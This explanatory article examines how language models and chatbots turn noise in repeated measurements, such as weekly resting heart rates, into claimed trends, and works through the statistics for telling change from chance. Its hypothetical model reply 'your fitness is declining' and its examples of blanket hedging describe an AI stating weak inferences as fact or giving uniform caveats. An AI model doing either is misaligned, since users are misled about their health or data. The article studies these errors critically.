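# Language models that invent trends from noisy repeated measurements

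## What it means to invent a trend

A language model invents a trend when it presents chance variation in repeated measurements as a real rise or fall. Heart rates from a watch, monthly sales and daily share prices all go up and down even when nothing behind them has changed. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, to interpret these kinds of numbers. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a feature that draws on wearables and medical records to help users follow changes over time, and its *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis* offers business users a "personal AI analyst".

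Suppose a person's resting heart rate averages 60 beats per minute one week and 62 the next. The person gives both figures to a model, which replies that their fitness is declining. That reply depends on three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

The claim of a difference is only that 62 is higher than 60, which is true. The claim of a change is that the person's underlying rate, the level around which the daily readings scatter, has gone up. The two averages don't prove this, because the same heart in the same condition could well average 60 one week and 62 the next. The probability of that depends on the spread of the daily readings and can be calculated. The claim of a cause is that lost fitness pushed the rate up. This can only be true if the change is real, and even a real change could have other explanations.

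The cause in this example sounds plausible, which is part of the problem. *Measure by measure*, a paper on how to define resting heart rate, describes it as an indicator of fitness and of response to training, but also as highly variable, with many influences. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) suggests that changes over weeks to months might indicate a change in fitness, while changes over days might reflect an infection or another physical trigger. A rise from one week to the next, if it were real, would not clearly fit either timescale. Some real rises also have neither cause. In the records of some 92,000 people who wore Fitbit trackers, the average rate rose by 2 beats between the end of July and the first week of January, so a person who compares a summer week with a winter one could find a true 2-beat rise with no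 change in fitness.

Everyday English blurs these claims. "Your heart rate rose from 60 to 62" can mean that the second reading was higher or that the heart itself sped up. "Your heart rate is rising" also suggests that the rise is continuing. Anyone counting how often models invent trends has to decide beforehand which wordings claim a change, and the count will depend on that decision.

### Noise and trend

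Repeated measurements are readings of the same quantity at two or more times. Noise is the variation between them that does not reflect a lasting change in that quantity. It comes from both the measuring device and temporary changes in the quantity itself, though people tend to think only of the device.

*Metrology part 1*, a guide to the vocabulary of measurement, describes a catheter in an artery that shows a blood pressure of 120 while a cuff on the upper arm, at the same moment, shows 150. The error of 30 has a random part, which differs from one reading to the next, and a systematic part, which pushes readings the same way each time. A constant systematic error does little harm when the question is whether something has changed. If the cuff always reads 30 too high, a rise from 150 to 155 is still a rise of 5. The problem comes when the systematic error shifts, for example because the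 person buys a new watch or starts to take the reading in the evening or sitting up. The average then moves and stays at its new level, just as it would in a real change, even though the heart has not changed. *Measure by measure* lists time of day, body position, rest beforehand and the method of measurement among the things that can influence a reading.

The other source of noise is real variation in the quantity being measured. A heart beats faster on some mornings than on others, and an accurate watch will record the difference. Quer and colleagues put the standard deviation of one person's daily resting rate, roughly the typical distance of a reading from that person's own average, at about 3 beats per minute. Even if all of that variation is real, it is still noise when the question is whether the rate has changed permanently.

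In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, divided variation into common cause, which is expected from the ordinary working of a process, and special cause, which points to something unusual. Hospital managers and factory engineers have long used these terms. NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2022), a guide for staff of the English health service, illustrates them with a journey to work. The journey takes a little longer on some days because of traffic or a queue for the lift (common cause), and an hour longer on the day the train breaks down (special cause). Shewhart's division does not exactly match the one between noise and trend. A broken-down train is a special cause, but the journey is back to normal the next day. Three days of fever can also raise a heart rate without starting a trend. Those days count as noise if the purpose is to track fitness, but not if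 it is to detect infection.

A trend is a sustained rise or fall in the underlying quantity, not just in the readings. Inferring one from readings requires knowing how much they vary without a trend. That knowledge can come from elsewhere, so Adam Sewell-Jones slightly overstates the problem in the foreword to the NHS guide when he complains that a comparison of two points "tells you nothing about trends and how much the data varies naturally". If a person's daily heart rate usually stays within a few beats of 60, a weekly average of 80 is hard to attribute to chance. But averages of 60 and 62 on their own leave out the spread of the seven daily readings behind each, which could have helped to show whether there was a trend.

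### False alarms, hits and the evidence threshold

Nobody knows a real person's underlying heart rate for certain, so nobody can mark the model's claim right or wrong. Researchers therefore use null data, which they have made or altered so that it contains no real change or effect. For example, a few lines of code can produce two weeks of readings that scatter around a fixed 61 beats per minute. If a model reports a rise in these readings, it has raised a false alarm, which is a claim of change where there is none. Many papers call this a "false positive" or "Type I error". If the researcher adds 3 beats to every reading in the second week and the model reports a rise, the report counts as a hit.

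Hits and false alarms have to be considered together. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) illustrates why with an invented experiment in which a believer in spirit voices and a sceptic each listen to 100 clips of radio noise, half of which contain a faint voice. The believer hears a voice in 92% of the clips that have one and 48% of the clips that have none, while the sceptic hears one in 58% and 9%. Hits alone would make the believer look like a much better listener, because they leave out the believer's many false alarms.

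Two separate things lie behind those percentages. One is the evidence threshold, which is how much evidence a judge requires before claiming that something is there. The believer's is low. The other is discrimination, the ability to tell the real thing from noise wherever the threshold happens to be. Anderson measures discrimination with a standard formula,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

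where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 1.46 for the believer and 1.54 for the sceptic. So the believer hears no better, and in fact very slightly worse. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from how readily each one reports a voice.

The same applies to a model that comments on heart rates. If it claims a change whenever two weekly averages differ by more than 1 beat per minute, it will catch many real changes but also raise many false alarms. Raising the threshold to 4 beats per minute will reduce both, but it won't make the model better at distinguishing real changes from noise. To do that, the model would need to use more of the data, such as the spread of the daily readings or a longer history.

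A low threshold is sometimes appropriate. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology paper that uses the same theory, notes that an observer can adjust the threshold to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. A monitor for someone at high risk of a dangerous infection should react to weak evidence, because a missed infection does far more harm than an unnecessary phone call. Reacting early is much less useful in a weekly comment on a healthy person's fitness. The reply about declining fitness is bad because it stated a conclusion drawn from weak evidence as fact.

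### Reading numbers and running code

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and performs language tasks, such as writing or summarising. The prompt is the input the user supplies. In the simplest case, the prompt contains the heart rates as text, and the model replies in text. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these may include some arithmetic. But nothing guarantees that the model will work out how widely the readings scatter before it comments on them.

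In other systems, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it on the data, and the model describes the output, which it receives as text. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the chatbot writes and runs Python code for some data-analysis tasks. *Analyze data*, Mistral's guide to a similar feature, suggests the request "Show me monthly revenue trends as a line chart", which presupposes that there are trends to show. An agent is a model that uses such tools in steps. It can load a dataset, run a test, look at the result and choose what to run next, with little or no human oversight.

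Running code should remove most arithmetic errors, but the model still has to choose the right calculation. A program that subtracts a heart rate of 60 from one of 62 will correctly return 2, and the model can still write "your fitness is declining" underneath. Comparing those 2 beats with the ordinary spread of the person's readings would help assess the claim of change, but the model has to write a program that does this and then word its reply to fit the result. OpenAI advises users to review the code, the outputs and the assumptions before they rely on an analysis. That is sound advice, but users would have to notice that a calculation was missing.

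### Misread numbers and over-interpreted ones

Long before chatbots, researchers who built software to write reports from data catalogued its mistakes, but most of their categories don't describe invented trends. *Generation Challenges* (2021), which reports on a shared task in checking computer-written sports reports, separates errors in copying a number from errors in calculating one. Giving Smith 20 points when the score sheet shows 10 is a copying error, while a wrong half-time score is a calculating error because the software had to add up the separate quarters.

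Research on chart captions also describes mistakes about direction. *VisText* (2023), a dataset of charts for training and testing caption software, gives the example of a caption stating that Americans ate more sweet corn per person in 2019 than in 2000, although consumption had fallen. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023) calls this a trend error and uses a separate category, magnitude error, for captions that describe a gentle slope as sharp. In both papers, "trend" means the direction of the line on the chart. A checker can catch all of these mistakes by comparing the caption with the chart.

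That check does not work on an invented trend. The model has read 60 and 62 correctly and put them in the right order. Its mistake is in what it infers from them, and the two numbers contain no evidence against that inference.

| The model writes | What is wrong | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "You averaged 60, then 65." | Misread number | The two averages |
| "Your average fell by 2 beats." | Wrong direction | The two averages |
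| "Your average was 2 beats higher." | Nothing: it states a difference | The two averages |
| "Your resting heart rate is rising." | Over-interpreted: it claims a change | How much this person's weekly averages vary anyway |
| "Your fitness is declining." | Over-interpreted: it claims a cause | Evidence of a real change, then evidence against illness, season and the rest |

Two of the chart categories touch on this problem. *VisText* allows a line to be "stable" as well as increasing or decreasing, so somebody has to judge how much a stable line may vary. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* has an "out-of-context" category for captions that mention something the chart does not contain. "Fitness" would belong there, since a chart of heart rates does not show fitness. But it would belong there even if fitness really were declining, and the category would not cover "your resting heart rate is rising".

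An invented trend also fits Bengio and colleagues' broad definition of a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The word usually brings to mind a made-up quotation or court case, which a reader can catch by looking it up. Looking up 60 and 62 won't reveal an invented trend, because both numbers are right and the error is in claiming that they show a change.

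### The opposite error

A model can also dismiss a real change as noise. Specialists in health care quality treat the two errors as a pair. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Avoid Two Common Mistakes with a Shewhart Chart* warns managers against treating a normal result as a unique event and against ignoring a special one because they assume it is normal. The two errors have different consequences. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation* calls it "tampering" to react to ordinary variation as if it had a special cause, and says this may make the variation worse. NHS Improvement describes fruitless searches for the cause of a "deterioration" that was only normal variation.

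A reader who makes the opposite error, missing a real change, loses whatever warning it would have given. The NHS guide prints a performance table in which one measure falls from 86 in January to 81 in August. Every month meets the target of 75, so the table is what the guide calls a "sea of green", and busy readers skip over the decline. Only a longer series would show whether the decline is more than noise, but a reader who never notices it will not look for one. Missing a change in heart rate can have medical consequences. Quer and colleagues cite earlier work in which resting heart rate rose before the diagnosis of an acute infection or a worsening of asthma.

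A test for invented trends has to include real changes as well as null data. A model that always answers "no real change" would get a perfect score on null data, but it would miss every real change, such as an infection, a slump in sales or a loss of fitness.

Blanket hedging, which means attaching the same caution to every claim, also fails to separate noise from real change. A model that adds "this may just be normal variation" to every reply will seldom be flatly wrong. But it will give the same caveat to someone whose rate went from 60 to 62 and someone whose rate went from 60 to 80, when only the first person should be reassured by it.

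## When a difference counts as change

A rise from 60 to 62 beats per minute is evidence of change only if it is larger than the differences that appear between readings when nothing has changed. The noise in a single reading determines the size of those differences.

### Why a difference is noisier than a reading

The usual starting point is a simple model:

reading = true value + error

The true value is the average that a very large number of readings would give, and the error is the difference between one reading and that average. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a lecture on clinical measurement, gives the example of a person who cannot blow into a lung-function meter in exactly the same way each time. Error in this sense is different from a mistake, such as writing down 9.4 litres instead of 4.9.

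If the true value is the same on both occasions, the two readings differ only because of their errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. When each reading has a standard deviation of s, the difference has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so when the true value hasn't changed, 95% of differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s.

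*Statistics Notes* (1996), a short article in the BMJ, gives the example of schoolchildren who each blew into a peak flow meter four times. The first child scored 190, 220, 200 and 200 litres per minute. The standard deviation of a single child's readings, estimated from 20 children, was 21.5 litres per minute, so a difference of up to 60 between two readings from the same child would not be unusual.

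Checking only whether the second reading lies within 1.96s of the first ignores the error in the second reading, which is easy to forget. This check falsely reports a change in about 17% of unchanged pairs, instead of the intended 5%.

The calculation is also valid only if the error is about the same size at both readings. The lecture gives an exception, cotinine measured in children's saliva. At low levels, pairs of measurements differ by a few tenths, but one child near the top of the range had 9.3 and then 5.4. When the error grows with the level like this, statisticians usually work with percentages or logarithms.

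### The main tools

Several fields have arrived at much the same calculation under different names. In the table, SEM is the standard error of measurement, which is the s above. CVa and CVi are standard deviations expressed as percentages of the average. CVa is for the laboratory's analysis, and CVi is for natural variation within a person.

| Tool | Evidence of change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
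| Reliable change index | Difference ÷ (√2 × SEM) is beyond ±1.96 | The SEM, usually from other people |
| Minimal detectable change | Difference is larger than 1.96 × √2 × SEM | The SEM, usually from other people |
| Reference change value | Percentage difference is larger than 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²) | The laboratory's own CVa and a published CVi |
| Control limits for individual readings | A reading lies outside mean ± 2.66 × average moving range | A run of earlier readings |
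| Test of a fitted slope | Slope ÷ its standard error is beyond about ±2 | A series that scatters independently around a straight line |

The reliable change index comes from psychotherapy research. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, wanted to know whether individual clients had improved, which group averages don't reveal. Their invented client scores 32.5 before therapy and 47.5 afterwards. Scores on the scale have a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation between people is real and the rest is error. The standard error of measurement is therefore 7.5 × √(1 − 0.80), or 3.35. Multiplying it by √2 gives 4.74, the standard error of the difference between two scores. The client's gain of 15 points is 3.16 times that, well above the 1.96 cutoff for reliable change. According to *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, the index's inventors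 got the formula wrong in their first paper in 1984 and immediately accepted a correction in 1986.

The minimal detectable change comes from the same calculation, solved for the difference. For single daily heart rates with a standard deviation of 3, it is 8.3 beats per minute. It is hard to find a standard error of measurement (SEM) that contains no real change. *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale*, a study of questionnaires for rehabilitation patients, estimated the SEM from patients who reported little or no change between two rounds. The study also divided the threshold for one person by √N to get the threshold for the average of N people. This is why a seasonal swing of 2 beats per minute was clear in the average of Quer and colleagues' 92,000 Fitbit users, although the same swing would be very weak evidence of change in any one of them.

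Laboratories have to allow for variation in both the analyser (CVa) and the patient (CVi). *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* takes CVa from a laboratory's routine quality-control samples and CVi from a European database. The thresholds for a real change differ widely between tests. In *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, they are 3% for sodium, 17% for cholesterol and 56% for ALT, a liver enzyme. A single 10% threshold would miss important changes in sodium and raise frequent false alarms about ALT.

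For direct bilirubin the same table gives 103%, which cannot work for a fall because no value can fall by more than 100%. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* describes a logarithmic version with separate limits for rises and falls. It also notes that the standard method assumes the same CVi for everybody. The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. For creatinine, a test of kidney function, the table gives 27% at the stricter 99% level, while *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives 19% for another laboratory, using the same formula and level.

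Control limits require only the person's own past readings. They are the mean plus or minus 2.66 times the average moving range, where a moving range is the absolute difference between a reading and the one before. Advantive's *Formulas and Tables* lists the 2.66 multiplier. For independent readings from a bell curve, the moving range averages 1.128 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 2.66 (3 divided by 1.128) puts the limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. Suppose ten morning heart rates are 60, 62, 59, 61, 63, 60, 58, 61, 62 and 59. The mean is 60.5, the average moving range is 2.33 and the limits are 54.3 and 66.7, so a reading of 67 would be worth a second look. If the rate jumped by 10 beats halfway through the record, the jump would affect only one moving range, whereas it would inflate the ordinary standard deviation and make limits based on it much wider.

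A slope test suits the claim that a heart rate "is rising" because it uses the order of all the readings. With 14 independent daily readings and a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, the fitted line has to rise by about 0.39 beats per minute each day, or 5 from the first day to the last, to count as change. Over eight weeks of daily readings, a total rise of 2.7 is enough.

### The heart rate example

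The two weekly averages of 60 and 62 need one more step than single readings, because averaging reduces noise. If daily readings have a standard deviation of 3 and are independent, then:

standard deviation of a weekly average = 3 ÷ √7 = 1.13

standard deviation of the difference between two weeks = √2 × 1.13 = 1.60

threshold for a 5% test = 1.96 × 1.60 = 3.1 beats

A 5% test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The rise of 2 beats is below the threshold of 3.1 beats. Someone who hadn't changed would still show a gap of at least 2 beats, up or down, in about one in five pairs of weeks.

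The answer depends on the standard deviation of 3, which is an average across Fitbit users. *Analyzing changes in respiratory rate to predict the risk of COVID-19 infection* (Miller, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2020) reports an average standard deviation of 4.83 over 30 nights in 25,000 users of another wearable, the WHOOP strap, which gives a threshold of 5.1 beats. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the strap took its reading from the last five minutes of deep sleep. *Using Statistical Time-Series Forecasting to Predict the Resting Heart Rate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.4 for one marathon runner followed for two years, which gives a threshold of 2.5. A rise of 2 beats is below all of these thresholds and would count as change only for someone whose daily standard deviation was below about 1.9.

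The two periods also have to be comparable. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* found that heart rates were higher on weekend nights, by a median of 3.2 beats per minute in the quarter of people with the largest difference. Two full weeks each include a weekend, but if the person didn't wear the watch on one of those weekends, the averages could differ for that reason alone.

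### When one day resembles the next

The threshold of 3.1 assumes that a high reading on Monday doesn't make a high reading on Tuesday more likely. But a cold or several nights of poor sleep can raise several readings in a row. Autocorrelation is the tendency of a reading to resemble the one before it. With a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.5, a reading 4 beats above the mean is followed, on average, by one 2 beats above it.

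Seven days that resemble each other contain less information than seven independent ones. If the correlation halves with each further day of separation, a week is worth only about 2.9 independent days, and the standard deviation of a weekly average rises from 1.13 to 1.77. The end of one week also resembles the start of the next, which brings the two averages slightly closer together. With both effects included, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2.35, and the threshold is 4.6 beats. A gap of 2 beats or more would appear in about 40% of unchanged pairs of weeks. Keeping the threshold at 3.1 would give a false alarm in 18% of them.

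A well-known shortcut replaces the number of readings N with N(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the autocorrelation. *Methods for Estimating Wet Bulb Globe Temperature From Remote and Low‐Cost Data* used it for heat measurements in Alabama. Here it reduces seven days to 2.3 and gives a threshold of 5.4, which is too high because the shortcut is an approximation for long series and treats the two weeks as unrelated.

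The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real values seem to vary widely. When Chen and colleagues forecast each day's rate by repeating the previous day's, the size of the errors implied an autocorrelation of about 0.25, which would put their runner's threshold at 3.0. Fitbit data suggest a much stronger autocorrelation. Quer and colleagues report that a person's highest and lowest readings in a week typically differed by only 3 beats, whereas seven independent readings with a standard deviation of 3 would usually span about 8. Most of the variation in these people must therefore have come from slow movements over weeks and months, so 3.1 is probably too low a threshold for them.

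Slow movements of this kind look much like trends. *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from “time-of-the-day” confounding in mobile health studies* simulated readings with an autocorrelation of 0.95 and found that they drifted instead of zigzagging around the mean. The Australian news site Crikey published a more extreme example, a simulated series with a true rise of 0.05 at every step, plus noise in which each random shock carried over in full to all later readings. A line fitted to one stretch of 260 observations showed a statistically significant fall. Heart rates don't wander without limit as that noise did, but the example is a fair warning that drift can produce a highly significant result in a slope test.

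Autocorrelation can hide real effects as well as cause false alarms. The simulation with a correlation of 0.95 also alternated readings taken before and after an activity. Each "before" reading had an "after" reading right next to it, so the two averages came out closer together than they would have with independent readings. An ordinary test assumes independent readings, so in this design it overestimates the noise in the difference and misses real effects.

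Statistical corrections help, but only to a limited extent. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* found that tests became less able to detect real changes as autocorrelation increased, even with a method designed to deal with it. It warns that such methods can behave poorly even with 100 time points. Two weeks of heart rates are far too few to estimate autocorrelation reliably. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* reanalysed 190 published series and found that the choice of method could alter the estimated slopes and p-values enough to change the conclusion. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no change.)

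### Patterns that noise produces

Even fully independent noise contains convincing patterns. Three different numbers can come in six orders, one steadily rising and one steadily falling, so three random readings run in one direction one time in three. One time in six, chance alone would make each of three monthly sales figures higher than the one before, so the rise by itself does not justify the description "a consistent upward trend."

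Users of control charts require longer runs. *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia*, a review of 15 years at a children's surgery centre, counted a trend only when six points in a row rose or fell. *Interpretable Framework for Sleep Monitoring* applies the same rule to heart rate during sleep. Six random readings have a 1 in 360 chance of steadily rising or falling. But a year of daily readings contains 360 sets of six consecutive days, so a heart rate with no real change would still produce about one such "trend" a year.

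The same arithmetic applies to checking many quantities. A health app might compare sleep, steps, weight, breathing rate and other measures with last week's values. If it tests 20 unchanged and independent measures at the 5% level, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one is about 64%. If the app then reports only the most striking result, the user sees one apparently significant change and doesn't know about the other 19 comparisons.

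A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 measures, each is tested at 0.25%, and the threshold for the weekly heart rate rises from 3.1 to 4.8 beats. This higher threshold also means more missed changes. The number of tests has to include every comparison, even those that someone made by glancing at a chart and dismissing it.

Regression to the mean can also make noise look like change. A reading far above average is usually high partly because of its error, and the next reading will have a new error. If a person's true heart rate is 60 and one morning's reading is 66, the best guess for another independent reading is 60, so the rate will seem to have improved by 6 beats whatever the person did in between. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the best guess for the next day is 63, so the apparent improvement is more gradual and looks even more like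 recovery.

The effect can be calculated when only one score is available. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating a person's true score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Their invented client scored 32.5 in a group that averaged 40, so the estimate is 0.80 × 32.5 + 0.20 × 40, or 34. Even without therapy, the client would be expected to gain about 1.5 points on a second test. That is a tenth of the client's 15-point gain, but it would be half of a 3-point gain. The problem is worst when an extreme reading prompts the question. People are more likely to ask about their heart rate after an alarming morning than after an ordinary one, and later readings will tend to be lower whether or not they drink the herbal tea.

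### Real changes, important changes and missing evidence

A change that statistics show is real can still be too small to matter, so someone has to decide how large it needs to be. Jacobson and Truax imagine an obesity treatment after which people lose an average of 2 pounds, while an untreated group loses nothing. The statistical effect could be large if weight loss varied little within each group, but 2 pounds would still be trivial. They therefore also asked whether a client had ended up closer to the healthy average than to the patients' average. On their invented scale, those averages are 60 and 40, so the dividing line is 50. A client who reached 47.5 had reliably improved but had not crossed that line. The same client did cross the line under another of their criteria, which puts it at 45.

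The reverse mistake is to treat a difference that fails a test as proof that nothing happened. In the heart rate example with independent days, the 95% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, is 2 ± 3.1, or from a fall of about 1 beat to a rise of about 5. It is fair to describe this result as "no evidence of change" but not as "your heart rate is stable", because a rise of 4 beats would fit the readings as well as no rise. A comparison of two weeks would also detect a true rise of 3 beats only 46% of the time, or 25% with an autocorrelation of 0.5.

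*Reliable change and the reliable change index* uses suitable terms for differences between repeated measurements, sorting people into reliably improved, reliably deteriorated and "indeterminate". Many people in the last group may have changed by less than the test could detect, so calling them "unchanged" could be wrong.

Showing that nothing important has changed requires a different test, called an equivalence test. The analyst first decides what size of change would matter, say 3 beats, and claims stability only if the data rule out a larger change in either direction. By convention, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −3 and +3. For the two weeks with independent days, it runs from −0.6 to 4.6, so the readings show neither a change nor the absence of an important one.

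More data can show both whether the rate changed and whether the change was large enough to matter. Suppose the person had averaged 60 over eight weeks and 62 over the next eight, again with independent days. The threshold for a change would be 1.1 beats, and the rise of 2 would clearly exceed it. The 90% interval for the rise would run from 1.1 to 2.9, which is within the margin of 3, so the change would be smaller than the amount that mattered.

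### Choosing the threshold

The mathematics does not require a false alarm rate of 5%. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* deals with a routine check in which a laboratory compares each result with the patient's previous one. It uses a multiplier of 2.58 instead of 1.96 to keep false alarms at or below 1%, which raises its creatinine threshold from about 15% to 19%. Someone who cares only about rises can use 1.65, as long as they decide this before seeing which way the readings went. This lowers the weekly heart rate threshold to 2.6 beats.

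Miller and colleagues moved their threshold in the other direction. Their program used breathing rates during sleep to estimate the probability that a person had COVID-19, and it raised an alarm at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Their reason was that a false alarm makes someone isolate unnecessarily, while a missed infection could spread to other people. They admit that they did not choose 0.3 very rigorously, but the logic can be made exact. If p is the probability of a real change, an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence, p × cost of a miss, exceeds the expected cost of speaking, (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. That is the case when

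p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 is appropriate when a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.09 when it is ten times as bad.

The p in this formula differs from the p-value in a significance test. Jacobson and Truax blur the two when they write that a score is unlikely to reflect no real change if its index is above 1.96. At that threshold, 5% of unchanged people cross it, but the share of people crossing it who are unchanged can be far higher, because that share also depends on how common real changes are. In one of Miller and colleagues' validation datasets, the alarm went off on 36.5% of infected days and 4.7% of healthy days, and 74% of alarms were correct. About a quarter of the days in that dataset were infected. If only 1% had been, about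 7% of the same program's alarms would be correct. A weekly comment on a healthy person's heart rate is closer to the second situation, so it needs fairly strong evidence to call a small rise a change.

### When the noise level is unknown

All of these tools need an estimate of the noise, and a user who types in two averages hasn't given one. The best source is the person's own history. *Prediction interval* gives the example of an invented patient with ten earlier blood tests. Ten readings give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the calculation uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96. The patient's glucose then rises from 4.22 one day to 5.11 the next. The difference is significant for this patient, but a check against the population's normal range alone would miss it because both values are inside that range.

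For the heart rate example, the 14 daily readings behind the two averages would help in the same way. If they had a standard deviation of 3 within each week, and the days were independent, the multiplier would be 2.18 and the threshold 3.5 beats.

Without any history, the only option left is to borrow a figure from other people. In Miller and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of a user's nightly heart rate averaged 4.83 beats per minute, but this figure itself had a standard deviation of 1.77 between users. Two weeks would have to differ by 3.2 beats to count as a change for a fairly steady user, at 3.1, and by 6.9 for a fairly variable one, at 6.6. A rise of 2 beats falls short for both, so a model can answer cautiously without knowing which kind of user is asking. A rise of 5 beats would count as a change only for the steadier user.

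## How people read noise as change

People seldom do such calculations before deciding that a number has gone up. Psychologists have studied the resulting mistakes for more than fifty years, and several have used null data in their experiments. Their results let us compare language models with people, whether or not the models learned to make these mistakes from human writing.

### The law of small numbers

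Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one likely cause in "Belief in the law of small numbers" (1971). By the law of large numbers, the average of a random sample settles close to the population average as the sample grows. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people, including trained researchers, expect small samples to behave the same way. They asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that the results from another 10 people, tested separately, would also be significant. The median answer was 85%. If the true effect is as large as the first result suggests, a group half the size should give a z of about 2.23 ÷ √2, or 1.58. A one-sided test requires 1.65, so the probability is slightly under 50%.

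Someone who expects the average of a few readings to match the true value almost exactly will see change too often. They expect seven readings of an unchanged heart rate of 60 to average almost exactly 60, so an average of 62 seems to need an explanation.

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same belief in people who had money at stake. Their participants overestimated the chance that a short run of coin flips would balance between heads and tails. Ten fair flips give exactly five heads only 25% of the time, and seven or more of the same side 34% of the time. Participants made the opposite mistake with large samples, expecting the share of heads to stray further from half than it does. The same person could therefore read too much into two weeks of heart rates and too little into four months of them.

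People also tend to call a sequence random when it alternates slightly more often than chance would make it, so genuine noise, with its longer runs, can look like a pattern. In *Perception and Identification of Random Events*, Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014) tested whether people fail to see the difference between random and non-random patterns, or see it but mislabel it. They showed 40 students squares of green and blue dots. Half of each square was random, and a distorted process produced the other half. Half of the students looked for the boundary between the two patterns, and the rest said which pattern was random. Across the experiments, people were better at telling the patterns apart than at naming the random one. Zhao and colleagues also criticise some older research for asking people to write down a random sequence, such as a coin might produce. That instruction can mean either "imitate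 a coin" or "write something that looks random", and some of the errors may come from the ambiguity.

### Judging before-and-after graphs by eye

Tracking a weekly heart rate is much more like the work of behaviour analysts, who treat problems such as aggression in children, than like judging coins or dots. These analysts plot one person's behaviour on the days before and after a treatment starts, and often decide by eye whether it worked. The textbooks assumed that this method was conservative, meaning it would miss small effects but seldom produce false alarms.

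Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, gave 27 computer-generated charts to 37 students on a postgraduate course in this kind of analysis. The charts combined three sizes of effect, three amounts of noise and autocorrelations of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. False alarm rates ranged from 16% to 84%, while the students missed real effects at most 22% of the time. Extra noise and positive autocorrelation both increased false alarms.

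The 84% figure is uncertain for three reasons, which Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021) gave in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence* before repeating the experiment. Each combination of conditions had only one chart, and a common statistical test also finds an effect in the chart behind the 84%, so the students may have seen an unrepresentative chart. Four of the five possible answers meant some kind of change, so a student who guessed evenly among them would have reported a change 80% of the time. And no answer allowed the students to express doubt, so nobody can tell confident mistakes from guesses.

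The most awkward objection is to the equation that generated the charts, which made each reading depend on the whole previous reading instead of only that reading's error. For example, with a constant of 20, an autocorrelation of 0.3 and no noise, a series that starts at 20 rises to 26, 27.8 and 28.3, then levels off near 28.6. The first ten points average about 1.2 less than the next ten, even though no treatment has had any effect. This rise disappears when the autocorrelation is 0, so the flaw alone could explain why autocorrelation seemed to cause false alarms.

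### The replication

Bishara and colleagues corrected the equation and used 20 new graphs for each condition. They described each graph as a record of a kindergarten child's aggression, with ten points before a move to a new classroom and ten after. The noise had a standard deviation of 5, and the autocorrelation was either 0 or 0.3. Half of the graphs contained a real effect, which raised the last ten points by 5.

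The participants chose among six buttons, from "definitely no effect" to "definitely an effect", and each button was also a bet of one to three points. They began with 250 points, worth $5, and won or lost 2 cents a point. After 40 practice graphs with the correct answer shown each time, they judged 80 more without feedback. The first sample was 50 American adults from an online work platform. The false alarm rates for this group depend on how confident an answer has to be before it counts:

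| Answers that count as a false alarm | Autocorrelation 0 | Autocorrelation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer of "an effect" | 33% | 49% |
| "Probably" or "definitely" an effect | 20% | 34% |
| "Definitely" an effect | 9% | 20% |

Autocorrelation causes false alarms, many of them made with confidence, but it hardly changed how often people detected real changes. The graphs themselves don't explain the false alarms, because a statistical test designed for autocorrelated data gave false alarms on only two of the 20 null graphs in each condition.

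The customary 5%, with which Bishara and colleagues compare these rates, is too strict a standard for this game. Half of the graphs contained an effect, and the game penalized misses and false alarms equally, so a good player should have set a fairly low threshold for claiming an effect. All the real effects were rises of 5 points. A player who claimed an effect whenever the second average was more than 2.5 points above the first would raise a false alarm on 13% of null graphs without autocorrelation and 20% of those with it. The participants' false alarm rates were much higher than that, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 5% suggests.

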